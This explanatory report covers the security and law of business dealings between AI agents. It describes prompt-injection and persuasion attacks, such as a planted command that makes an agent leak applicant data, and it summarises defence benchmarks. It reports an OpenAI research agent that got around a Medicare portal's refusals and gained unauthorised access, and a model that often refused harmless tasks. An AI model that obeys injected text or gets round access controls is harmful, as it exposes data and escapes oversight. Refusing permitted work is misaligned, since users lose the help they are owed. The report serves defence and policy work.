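Agents have to keep the label when they hand work to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed how losing it can leak data, using three agents that each ran CaMeL. They told a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a named person. A database agent fetched the data, which included a planted command to email it to an outside address, and a notification agent sent the messages. The command didn't change the plans of the coordinator or the database agent, but the coordinator copied the summary, command included, into its instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole text as its user's request and sent the data to both addresses.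 The purchasing agent made the same mistake as the coordinator in the earlier payment example, when it passed on the supplier's account number as "confirmed".

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each task into a plain instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and any outside values, which travel separately with their labels. The planner can use these values without reading them. The software that runs the plan rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The payment agent would then receive an instruction to pay an invoice, along with an account number still labelled as the supplier's.

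They demonstrated the fix only in hierarchies where one agent calls another as it would call a tool, and left for future work the case of agents that deal with each other as equals. Tracing a claim to its origin is even harder between companies. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies lack shared logs and that a model blends its inputs so thoroughly that nobody can trace which one led to a given output. The manufacturer may never learn where the supplier's agent got a claim, but it can still label everything that arrives from the supplier as the supplier's word, which is enough for the rule about bank accounts.

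Labels are also only as reliable as the company's method of assigning them. Narisetty and colleagues note that labelling systems generally trust whatever the user types. If a purchasing manager pastes a supplier's email into her request, the system therefore treats the supplier's text as her own instruction. They also describe a system that trusts values with no label, when the safer default is to distrust them.

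### Keeping suppliers and agents apart

A purchasing agent that negotiates with four suppliers in one long session may reveal one supplier's price to another, or apply one supplier's claim to another's order. Using a separate session and memory for each supplier prevents both. The agent can then no longer use one supplier's offer to bargain with another, but a program can pass the lowest price between sessions as a number with no accompanying text. Separate sessions don't stop any of the three messages, because each can do damage without a second supplier.

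Trust zones apply the same idea to a company's own agents. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* recommends sorting agents into tiers such as public, internal and privileged. Network settings limit which tiers can connect, and each agent also checks who is calling. The supplier's sales agent can't contact a payment agent in the privileged tier, even if it learns the payment agent's address.

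But the three messages reach the purchasing agent by a permitted route, and it would then pass the false account number to the payment agent in a permitted task. This example shows why AWS warns against trusting all internal agents by default. The AWS guidance includes no measurements, so it doesn't show how much zones reduce losses in practice.

### Putting a number on the worst case

A cap on each order doesn't limit the total loss, because a persuaded agent can place many orders. The most it can lose before somebody reviews its work is

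*L* = *C* × *N*

where *C* is the cap per transaction and *N* is the number of transactions it can complete before the review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the purchasing agent may spend €20,000 per order and place 15 orders a day, and that a manager reviews the orders every evening. The agent could lose €300,000 in a day. If every order above €2,000 needed the manager's approval, the agent could lose at most €30,000 a day by itself.

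The lower cap's effect on routine ordering depends on how large the orders usually are. If the manufacturer places 200 orders a month and 180 of them are under €2,000, the manager approves about one order per working day and the agent handles the other 90% alone. In this example, the lower cap reduces the worst case tenfold and still leaves the agent most of its work.

The calculation assumes that software outside the model enforces both limits, and that *N* includes the orders of every agent sharing the budget. It also assumes that the evening review catches the bad orders, and that no order commits the manufacturer to more than its price, for instance through a cancellation penalty.

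Capping data is harder, because leaking a single file can do all the damage and can't be undone. It is safer not to give the agent the file at all. The second part of Abdelnabi and colleagues' system makes personal details vaguer before the assistant receives them, so a home address becomes "the Paris area" and an exact age becomes "adult". The model that does this never receives the outside agent's messages, so the outside agent can't persuade it to reveal more. Likewise, the purchasing agent needs the quantity and date for the next order but not the sales forecast, and a hidden command can't make it send the forecast if it has no access to that file.

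Making details vaguer worked much better than passing on or withholding each item whole. With GPT-5 on travel tasks, attackers extracted private details in 67.3% of attempts against an all-or-nothing filter and 5.5% against the full system, which also used the fixed format. This comparison slightly overstates the full system's advantage, because it used the same two user profiles from which the researchers had derived their rules. On profiles not used to derive the rules, the full system still limited leaks to about 9%.

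### Confirmation, delay and approval

The most direct way to stop the false bank details is to check them through a second channel. Somebody in finance phones the supplier, on a number already on file, and asks whether the account has changed. If the number came from the message, the attacker would choose who answered, as happened when three false auditors vouched for each other on Microsoft's platform. Asking the sales agent again wouldn't help, because the attacker controls it. Suppliers rarely change banks, so these calls take little time.

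A delay gives people time to make such a call. The manufacturer could hold the first payment to any new account for two days, which does no harm when an invoice is due in 30 days. The same delay would be expensive if a production line had stopped and needed the part to restart. An exception for urgent orders should require a person's approval, or an attacker will claim that everything is urgent.

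Human approval could stop any of the three messages, but only if the approver has information that the agent lacked or ignored. A manager who reads "account confirmed" in the agent's summary knows no more than the payment agent did. The approval request should show the original message, its sender and the company's own relevant records. Requests must also be rare enough that the manager keeps reading them.

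### What the tests found

An agent that does nothing is safe from every attack, so *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) measured task completion as well as attack success. An assistant planned a trip, a home purchase or an insurance package for its user by talking to an outside service agent, which carried out one of 864 attacks. In 611 of them, the outside agent tried to extract private details, and in the other 253 it tried to get the assistant to do something harmful, such as cancelling the user's medical appointment or buying unwanted extras. The requests resembled ordinary business and usually came on the second or third turn, after the two agents had made some progress.

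Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the same attacks with their fixed format and data filter in place. The table gives the travel results as "without defence → with defence". The last column shows the share of the required plan that the assistant completed during the harmful-action attacks.

| Model | Harmful actions | Leaks of private details | Plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% → 1% | 56% → 7% | 94% → 98% |
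| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% → 2% | 67% → 9% | 90% → 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% → 1% | 28% → 8% | 79% → 91% |
| GPT-5 | 55% → 3% | 89% → 8% | 95% → 97% |

The defence hardly hurt the assistants' performance here, and three of the four models completed more of the plan with it. The researchers suggest this is because the assistants had less irrelevant text to deal with. But travel planning suits a fixed format unusually well, and two of the people who designed the defence also designed the benchmark. The tests included no attacks written to defeat the format. The assistants also had no trusted source for checking claims, and no person approved their actions, so the results don't show how well checking claims or human review works.

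Separating the planner from the reader reduced task completion much more. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent handed parts of each task to specialist agents, then tested each model on 949 combinations of task and attack. Each cell below gives the result with no defence, with CaMeL in each agent separately, and with labels kept between agents. They measured task completion in runs without attacks.

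| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 87% / 73% / 66% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 69% / 54% / 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0.0% | 78% / 38% / 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% | 76% / 42% / 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 28% / 13% / 7% |

With GPT-4.1, the full defence stopped every attack but also blocked about two thirds of the useful work. With GPT-5.5, it blocked about a quarter of the useful work and brought no measurable gain, because none of these attacks worked on that model even without the defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks would probably succeed, since every leading model tested in a large public competition was broken. Fable 5 scored low partly because it often refused harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91%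 with no defence and 84% with either version of CaMeL.

Only about nine of the 4,745 attacks in the table got past agents that ran CaMeL separately, so keeping labels between agents seems to add little protection against those attacks. But they came from a fixed list, and none targeted the handover between agents. The attack on the job applicants' data targeted the handover and succeeded.

The completion scores may also be too high. In one published run, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites. The planner wrote that it was "very impressed with the clean design" before any model had read either site, yet Peters-Gill and colleagues present the run as a task completed safely.

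CaMeL's usefulness also depends heavily on the kind of task. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, while processing nearly three times as much text. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks that Li and colleagues wrote. *DRIFT* promotes a competing defence, but the result fits CaMeL's design, because a plan written in advance can't respond to unexpected events. An agent that works this way could reorder a known bearing, but if the supplier offered a substitute and the plan had no step for one, it would have to hand the order back to a person.

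### Attackers who adapt

Good scores against a fixed list of attacks have misled researchers before. Narisetty and colleagues describe how other researchers designed new attacks for each of twelve defences that relied on the model or a filter. Earlier reports had shown almost no successful attacks against most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

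Narisetty and colleagues then tried an adapted attack on Progent, a program that checks every tool call against written rules. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but they tested just one handwritten attack on one weak model.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more persistent attacker, an AI system that refined its attacks over hundreds of rounds against nine sets of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets, but a check on outgoing replies, written in ordinary code, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A program can recognise a fixed secret such as a password more easily than a paraphrased sales forecast, so the manufacturer shouldn't expect such a check to stop every leak.

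By contrast, *INFUSE* (2026) found no clear reduction in attacks from its own simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent, although a defence inside the model did help. The paper limits this conclusion to those versions, which controlled only the commands an agent ran. A company that copies only part of such a design may therefore get little of its protection.

### Why persuasion gets through

Software can stop prompt injection without judging the content of a supplier's text, by never treating that text as instructions. It can't stop persuasion by keeping the supplier's information from affecting the order, because the agent needs that information to buy sensibly. A lower unit price, for example, is a legitimate reason to order more bearings.

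The rule about bank accounts works because the manufacturer has a better source than the supplier's message. When the supplier is the only source, a provenance label shows that the claim came from the supplier, but the agent still has to decide whether to believe it.

Fixed formats help when persuasion depends on wording. About 61% of the harmful-action attacks in ConVerse were attempts to sell the user something unsuitable or unnecessary. Without the data filter, the fixed format cut GPT-5's rate of harmful actions on travel tasks from 55% to 1%. In one property example, the outside agent used urgency and speculative returns to promote a home $35,000 over budget. The assistant received only the property type, price and number of bedrooms, and asked for something cheaper.

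Persuasion that depends on content still got through. About three quarters of the remaining harmful actions came from outside agents steering the user's choices, mostly by offering real insurance products that the user didn't need. An offer of 5,000 cheap bearings would pass the same checks. The manufacturer could catch it with a rule based on its own records, such as holding any order that exceeds six months' normal use.

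### Training and automated screening

Developers can train models to resist manipulation without necessarily making them less useful. In the undefended travel tests, Claude Sonnet 4 took a harmful action in 4% of attacks and GPT-5 in 55%, although both completed about 95% of the plan. But Claude Sonnet 4's resistance was narrow, since it still leaked private details in 56% of attempts to extract them. An agent may also take few harmful actions because it does less overall. Claude Haiku 3.5 took a harmful action in 2% of attacks but completed only 64% of the plan.

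Automated screening uses another model to look for suspicious messages before they reach the agent. Narisetty and colleagues point out that attackers can inject instructions into the screening model too. Screening can also block helpful instructions. Two of the filters that Li and colleagues tested cut task completion almost to zero because they couldn't tell them from malicious ones.

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 is malicious, and the filter catches 90% of malicious messages but also flags 2% of harmless ones. It would flag about 21 messages in every 1,000, and on average 0.9 of those would be malicious. A manager who checked every flagged message would find nothing wrong more than 95% of the time, and might soon stop looking closely.

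Training and screening are still worth having because they reduce how often an attack reaches the spending cap. If they halved the number of successful attacks, the manufacturer's average loss would roughly halve too, but the most it could lose in a day would still be €30,000.

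## Contracts, standards and law

The manufacturer and the supplier can each govern their own agent, the first for purchasing and the second for sales, but neither company alone can govern the exchange between the agents. Technical limits reduce the loss when an exchange goes wrong, but they don't determine who bears the remaining loss. The companies can decide that in a contract. If they don't, a court will have to apply rules that developed mostly around dealings between people.

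### Who can act, and where nobody can

Reid and colleagues note that agents of different companies usually lack a shared framework. They contrast this with a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization. For each of their three tiers, they identify who could supply such a framework.

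| Tier | What one organisation can do alone | What it needs others for | What no existing body does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Set limits for every agent, inspect it and stop it | Learning from other companies' incidents | Make companies share what they learn |
| Federated | Limit and monitor its own agents | Agreed terms, shared logs, joint testing, monitoring of the whole market | Make rival vendors' identity systems work together |
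| Open | Narrow its agent's job, or refuse unverified counterparties | Voluntary standards, among those who adopt them | Issue identities to all agents, or halt a failure that spreads across platforms |

A stock exchange can suspend trading because it runs the market. If a poisoned tool spread through several registries and marketplaces, their operators would have to act together to stop it, and they have no forum for arranging that. Reid and colleagues add that an operator that triggered a halt might have no legal protection against claims from the businesses it interrupted.

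Some harms also have no obvious culprit. Suppose an insurer cuts its price slightly and thousands of customers' agents switch to it within minutes. The insurer raises its price in response, and the agents all move to another insurer, which also raises its price. Each agent has done what its principal wanted, so anyone harmed by the price swings has nobody in particular to sue.

Reid and colleagues identify these gaps but don't recommend laws to fill them. They also list controls without testing them, so their work is a better guide to who could act than to how much the action would help.

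### Terms for the pump companies

The table applies the kinds of terms Reid and colleagues describe to the earlier payment example. In that example, the supplier's hijacked sales agent falsely claimed that finance had confirmed a new bank account, and the manufacturer paid €18,400 into it.

| Term | What the contract could require | Effect on the false payment |
|---|---|---|
| Shared meanings | "Confirmed account" means that finance has phoned the supplier on a known number | The supplier's claim no longer counts as confirmation |
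| Standards of conduct | Agents may not announce new bank details | The message breaks the contract, so software can reject it |
| Joint testing | Both companies run their agents together, with one deliberately compromised | They may find the weakness before an attacker does |
| Signed logs | Each company signs the record of its own agent's actions | An investigator can see where the account number entered |
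| Incident notice | Each company reports a compromised agent within hours | The manufacturer can stop paying, if the supplier notices in time |
| Clearance period | Payments to new accounts wait two days | Staff have time to stop the payment |
| Dispute resolution | The companies name an arbitrator and agree what evidence counts | The arbitrator can decide who bears the €18,400 |

Agents also need to agree on the meaning of terms that trigger an action. As with the misread coffee order, a common message format isn't enough. The manufacturer's agent might fill in a field called "authorised" once a manager has approved the purchase, while the supplier's agent reads it as permission to ship and charge.

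Signing a log commits the supplier to its version of events but doesn't prove that the events happened. If the attacker has also altered the supplier's records, the manufacturer's own copy of the message is better evidence.

A right to cancel would do little here, because it binds the supplier, and the attacker who has the money has signed nothing. The payment therefore needs a delay before the money leaves. Cancellation works better for the 5,000 bearings that the purchasing agent ordered because of a one-sided argument, since the supplier still has the goods and is obliged to take the order back. The supplier may charge for that right, since a buyer could use it to reserve stock while looking for a better price.

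The contract can also assign the loss directly, preferably to whichever company could have prevented it most cheaply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 50 messages about a new account is fraudulent and each fraudulent message would divert €18,400. Paying without checking would then lose an average of €368 per message, while a phone call might cost €10. The manufacturer could agree to bear the loss if it pays without calling, and the supplier if its staff confirm a false account by phone.

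### Whose act was it?

The law in many places already accepts that software can make a contract. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets the "electronic agents" of two parties form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. The term covers any program that acts without a person's review. A federal statute from 2000 also protects such contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

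The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. According to the UN Information Service (2024), it covers transactions between machines and supplements earlier UNCITRAL texts on electronic commerce that more than 100 jurisdictions have enacted.

The Model Law and its official guide, published by UNCITRAL (2025), treat an automated system as a tool with no will or legal personality. The parties can agree how to attribute the system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result alone does not change this. The purchasing agent's order is therefore attributed to the manufacturer, and the sales agent's statement to the supplier. Attribution does not decide who owes compensation, which the Model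 Law leaves to other law.

Attribution becomes harder when an attacker has taken over an agent. UNCITRAL's guide suggests identifying the person with the strongest link to the action by considering who deployed the system, who controlled it and who gained. In the payment example, the supplier deployed the sales agent, but the attacker controlled the message and got the money. The guide also separates attribution from proving who really sent a message, so a court might need other rules on electronic messages.

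An optional article gives some protection against unexpected actions, including those caused by outside interference. The counterparty can't rely on an action if the party responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew or should have known this. If the purchasing agent normally buys 500 bearings and suddenly orders 500,000, the manufacturer has a good case. But if it orders 5,000 for a bad reason, the supplier may have had no cause to notice anything odd.

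*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that businesses could add to their own contracts without waiting for legislation. The European Law Institute is developing the terms with UNCITRAL and had not adopted this May 2026 draft. The draft gives three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", from which a party may be able to free itself. These definitions would produce different results in the earlier examples of the agent that bought servers after its limit had dropped from $20,000 to $10,000 and the one that bought 5,000 bearings within its €20,000 limit.

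| An outcome is unexpected if it | Servers above the corrected limit | 5,000 bearings |
|---|---|---|
| Falls outside limits or purposes stated in the contract | The buyer is bound unless the contract stated the lower limit | The buyer is probably bound |
| Was not reasonable for the parties to expect | The buyer is probably bound, if the deal looked ordinary | Depends on how unusual the order was |
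| Departs from limits or objectives the user set under the contract | The buyer may escape | The buyer is probably bound, unless the order breached a stated objective |

The third definition protects the server buyer at the seller's expense, because the seller may have had no way to see the new limit. None of the three definitions does much for a buyer whose agent stayed within its limits but was persuaded by a bad argument, because all three apply to the agent's actions regardless of its reasons.

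Under one version of the draft, a party that wants to escape a transaction must give prompt notice or lose the right to do so. Without this requirement, a buyer could wait to see whether prices fell before claiming that its agent's purchase was unexpected.

### When one agent misleads another

Even if the order binds the manufacturer at first, the law of misrepresentation may let it cancel the contract or claim damages. In England, a party can cancel a contract if a false statement of fact induced it to agree, even if the speaker believed the statement, although a court may award damages instead. US contract law generally allows a party to cancel if it justifiably relied on an important false statement. These rules are well established for people, but applying them to agents raises questions about knowledge and reliance.

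The supplier's knowledge matters most when the manufacturer claims damages. Fraud in English law requires that the speaker knew the statement was false, did not believe it, or did not care whether it was true. If the sales agent invents a deadline, the supplier's managers may never have heard of it. The Misrepresentation Act 1967 makes the manufacturer's claim easier, because the supplier must pay damages for a false statement unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. It is unsettled whether a company can have reasonable grounds for believing a statement that came only from its software.

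In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake when two trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority examined what that side's programmer had known. The programs always gave the same output for the same input, so the programmer's knowledge was a reasonable guide to what they would do. But a developer who trains a language model can't predict each sentence it will produce in a negotiation. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule for inferring a user's state of mind from the design and use of a system, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

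A company can't avoid liability simply by blaming its software, according to *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had misled a passenger about refunds, and the tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it involved a person relying on a chatbot rather than one agent relying on another. If a supplier's agent misstates a price to a buyer's agent, the supplier may argue that relying on the statement was unreasonable because the buyer's agent could have checked the published price list in a second.

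National laws differ more when an agent misleads by telling the truth selectively, as the sales agent did when it didn't mention the plan to discontinue the bearings. English law generally imposes no duty to volunteer such facts, although a half-truth can count as a false statement. The French Civil Code requires a party to disclose information of decisive importance if the other party legitimately doesn't know it, and the parties can't exclude this duty by contract. After the same conversation, the manufacturer could therefore bear the loss under English law and the supplier under French law. A clause requiring suppliers to announce planned discontinuations would avoid the dispute.

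Scholars have also proposed borrowing from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. A software agent is not a legal agent, because it is not a person. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued for treating programs as the legal agents of those who use them. The doctrine of apparent authority would then bind a company if its own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that its agent had permission. A seller of servers who had seen a valid $20,000 credential would have a strong claim. Chopra and White's proposal is still an argument about what the law should be, and treating the program as a tool often leads to the same result.

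The closest precedents for the diverted payment involve email. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker took over a car dealer's email and sent false payment details to another dealer, which paid the hacker about $736,000 for 20 cars. A US appeals court sent the case back for a trial on whether either dealer's carelessness had contributed to the loss, and which was better placed to prevent the fraud. A court taking that approach would weigh the supplier's failure to secure its sales agent against the manufacturer's failure to phone. The two companies might need a trial to decide who bears the loss, which a contract clause could have settled in advance.

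### What official guidance covers

Government and industry guidance on agents has grown quickly, but most of it covers how an organisation can secure its own systems. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on securing agents. It also published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, which proposes work but imposes no duties.

Singapore published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Reid and colleagues draw on it for two controls for exchanges between companies. Partners can jointly map the data that passes between them, so that each can check its legal duties, and they can tag data with its origin as it moves from agent to agent.

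OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, lists cascading failures and insecure communication between agents among its ten major risks for agentic applications. According to Reid and colleagues, it also warns that an attacker can exploit terms that two agents understand differently. Engineers can use the list to decide what to test, but it doesn't cover which company should pay when testing fails to catch a problem.

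National cyber agencies have focused on individual deployments. The Australian Signals Directorate co-wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The government's summary of the work by Reid and colleagues cites it as guidance on making a single agent safe. Britain's research funding agency, ARIA, instead has a programme on testing environments where agents compete and collaborate.

The EU's AI Act can apply to an agent, but it has no separate rules for exchanges between agents. It requires that natural persons be told when they are dealing with an AI system, so this duty doesn't require the sales agent to identify itself to the purchasing agent. The Act's strictest duties, which do not yet apply, concern listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. They would not normally cover an agent that buys bearings, whether it dealt with a person or another agent.

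President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it concerns internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These terms cover how each developer supervises itself and set no rules for exchanges between agents of different companies. Better supervision might still make such exchanges safer by catching faults in the models before release.

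### The Medicare portal and late notice

An incident in Australia shows why companies need to agree in advance how to report a problem. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent found a way around the portal's refusals by itself, so this was not a case of persuasion or trust escalation between agents.

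The direct harm was small. The agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. But Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 84 days after the access.

Documents tabled in parliament in November show where much of the delay occurred. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message about a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

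A rule requiring notice within, say, three days of discovery would have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email. It would not have shortened the roughly eight weeks before that, when nobody seems to have noticed the breach. Companies therefore need to monitor their agents as well as report on them. The affected organisation may be unable to detect a breach itself. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that this one might have gone undiscovered without the email.

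Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to establish more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying the company had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information". Early notice can cause false alarms and may reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it. Warning the affected organisation privately largely avoids revealing the weakness publicly, and the full report can follow once investigators know more.

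The pump companies could also learn from the handling of the email. Their contract should name a monitored address and a person to phone, and require a first notice within hours. It should also require each company to preserve its logs, because the receiving company can't investigate the other's agent. OpenAI and Services Australia had no such agreement for research agents, and an organisation with a public website can't sign one with everyone whose agent might visit.

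### Mandatory rules or voluntary standards?

Voluntary standards can develop faster than legislation, and companies can change standards that turn out badly. Vendors still disagree about how to identify agents and record their actions, so a law that required one technical design now might preserve its flaws. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner also argue for contracts on practical grounds, since legislators have other priorities and two businesses can agree on terms immediately.

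But voluntary standards work best among companies that already want to behave well. Reid and colleagues warn that a company whose agents hold back from overusing a shared resource will lose out to competitors whose agents don't. Some failures benefit everyone who would have to agree to prevent them. If sellers' agents learn to keep prices high, the sellers gain at their customers' expense, so they have little reason to write a rule against it. A marketplace operator could impose one, but there may be no such operator on the open web.

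Passing a law doesn't ensure that organisations follow it. Services Australia, for example, was often late in reporting data breaches to the privacy regulator. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 breaches that the agency reported between 2018–19 and 2024–25. The agency reported 117 of them (71%) at least 50 days after becoming aware of them. An internal audit in 2023 had already found that it was missing the 30-day legal deadline for assessing suspected breaches. Still, the reporting scheme gave auditors records and a deadline against which to judge the agency, which a purely voluntary scheme might not have provided.

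The case for mandatory rules is therefore strongest where the people at risk have no contract to rely on and the duty doesn't depend on a particular technology. A duty to report incidents meets both conditions. The Australian government is considering mandatory reports of AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI has said it would welcome them. A duty to name a person or company responsible for each agent would also be useful, although someone running an anonymous agent from abroad could evade it. Message formats and testing methods are better left to voluntary standards for now, because engineers are still learning which ones work.
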